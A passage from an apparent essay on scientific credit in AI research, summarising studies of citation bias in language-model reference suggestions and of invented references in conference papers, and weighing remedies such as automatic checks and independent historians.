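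This evidence does not show that companies get more credit than they deserve. Some company papers introduce tools that thousands of later papers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch software. Companies also work on popular topics, though *A narrowing of AI research?* found that some of their advantage remained after allowing for topic. The computer vision study ruled out the sharing of code and data as the reason. Merton proposed a better test in 1968, which is to track citations to the same discovery by people of unequal rank. Highway networks and Microsoft's residual networks would be a natural pair to test, but the two sides would first have to agree that they are the same discovery.

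### Which papers language models choose

Researchers now ask language models for references, and the suggestions are strongly skewed towards papers that are already famous. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of the suggested papers existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors.

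A larger experiment, reported in Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, covered 10,000 papers from many fields. About 90% of the real papers GPT-4o suggested as references were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate among the references in the original papers. This is a strong form of the Matthew effect, but both experiments used models that could not search, and such models will naturally suggest the papers mentioned most often in their training data.

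In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the papers to cite, so the models did not have to recall any from memory. The researchers collected 120 real, moderately well-cited papers on one topic, replaced the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each wrote 120 short texts. For each text, the model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and could cite at most ten. The tenth of the papers cited most often in these texts received 23 to 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice. Each model saw every paper about 30 times but, depending on the model, left between 2 and 20 papers uncited.

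The models' choices also overlapped. Even the best mixture of all eleven models kept 55% of the excess concentration, so using models from several companies would not solve the problem. Eight human experts, who completed 53 of the same tasks, showed no such shared preference. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% expected by chance on that smaller set. However, one person did most of the experts' work, and the models may have identified some papers from their titles. The models may also have been better at identifying good papers.

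Agreement between models is especially worrying for overlooked work. A researcher with unusual interests can still find a paper that most others ignore, as Griewank found Linnainmaa's, but this becomes less likely if everyone relies on models that omit the same papers.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid the sentences containing citations in 1,746 NLP papers from 2025 and had six language models fill them in. The human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7 to 10% of the time, and the models less than 2%. Several of the disputed firsts involve people who knew only their own community's work, so citing more strangers could help. But the models also preferred popular papers when citing work in support of a point, so the strangers they cite may already be famous. The models used 11 to 17% of their citations to criticise a paper or contrast it with the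 citing paper, compared with 19% for the human authors.

GPT-5 found ten solutions to Erdős's problems in old papers, which suggests that whether a model finds obscure work depends a lot on what people ask for. Sellke and Sawhney gave the model a precise problem, and a mathematician could check whether a paper solved it, however obscure the paper was. A request for suitable references has no such test, so people will usually accept a famous paper on roughly the right subject. Someone looking for precursors would probably do better to give a model an equation, ask who had derived it before, and read the papers it finds.

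### Invented references

Language models also produce references to papers that do not exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, matched references from 17,842 papers at the main NLP conferences against databases and checked the suspicious ones by hand. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.3% of papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.6%). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references at one computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 more from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software and so benefits from publicising invented references, found these 100.

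The rate is lower in medicine but rising there too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made the broadest estimate of invented references, using 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match a database, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four large collections of papers, assuming the trend up to August continued.

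Invented references waste readers' time and distort credit. Real scientists named on invented papers had, on average, 58% more citations than scientists named on comparable real references. Invented references can also spread when people copy them, as the wrong page number did in Simkin and Roychowdhury's study. Zhao and colleagues would miss some of these copied references, because they counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title.

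### What would help

There is little direct evidence for any of the proposed remedies, but the cases and the citation studies give some idea of what each could do.

A duty to search the literature would help most where the earlier work is recent and uses similar words. It could have prevented Nanda's guide from dating activation patching two years too late. It would have helped Rumelhart's group much less, because they would have had to search for "rounding error" to find a way to train neural networks. Models that compare the content of papers could make such searches more practical. But if reviewers enforced the duty by expecting longer reference lists, authors could satisfy them by copying more references they hadn't read.

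Automatic checks are a better answer to invented references, though they cannot detect earlier work that a paper fails to cite. Sakai and colleagues flagged references using only simple title matching, yet about three in four of the papers with at least four flagged references contained an invented one. They recommend that authors run such checks before submission. They oppose immediate penalties because a false reference may come from a faulty database rather than a language model.

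Corrections to published papers are useful, but journals are not good at making them. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained. If editors miss references to papers that don't exist, they are unlikely to notice that a reference to a real paper is missing. Corrections also reach few people who have already read the paper, and none who copy its references from somewhere else.

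Independent historians have a better record. Olazaran and Muehlhauser had no invention of their own to defend, and both consulted original documents or witnesses. But they were also among the last to investigate, and when Olazaran interviewed Widrow in 1989, Widrow got some dates wrong. Paying historians to interview researchers within a few years of an important result would be fairly cheap and would produce much better evidence. This would be especially useful for results that AI models helped to find, if companies let historians see the records.

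Searchable archives make old work easier to find. Wahle and colleagues cite a study by Verstak and colleagues, which found that computer scientists' citations of papers more than ten years old rose by 39% between 1990 and 2013. Verstak's group attributed the rise to easier online access. But NLP researchers began citing old work less after 2015, even though the literature had not become harder to search, so access cannot be the only factor. Archives are also of little use for work that nobody has scanned or translated.

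A more basic objection is that full credit is impossible. Every predecessor had predecessors, and a paper on neural networks that traced them all would have to go back through control theory to Leibniz and the chain rule. Even the 888 references in Schmidhuber's survey may not cover everyone. Readers also want to know which few papers to read next, and they can't learn that from a list of hundreds. In one trial, Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten citations, and the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and no longer showed any detectable preference. These lists were fairer but would have been nearly useless as a guide to reading. Even Wahle and colleagues, who worry about forgetting, say that some forgetting makes room for new ideas.

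This is a good reason not to demand complete lists, but it does not excuse a false claim to be first. Authors choose whether to make that claim, so it is reasonable to expect those who do to search more thoroughly. If they later learn of a predecessor, they can usually correct the claim by adding a sentence or a limiting word. Authors who make no such claim can cite one good history of the method and rely on it to cover the remaining predecessors.
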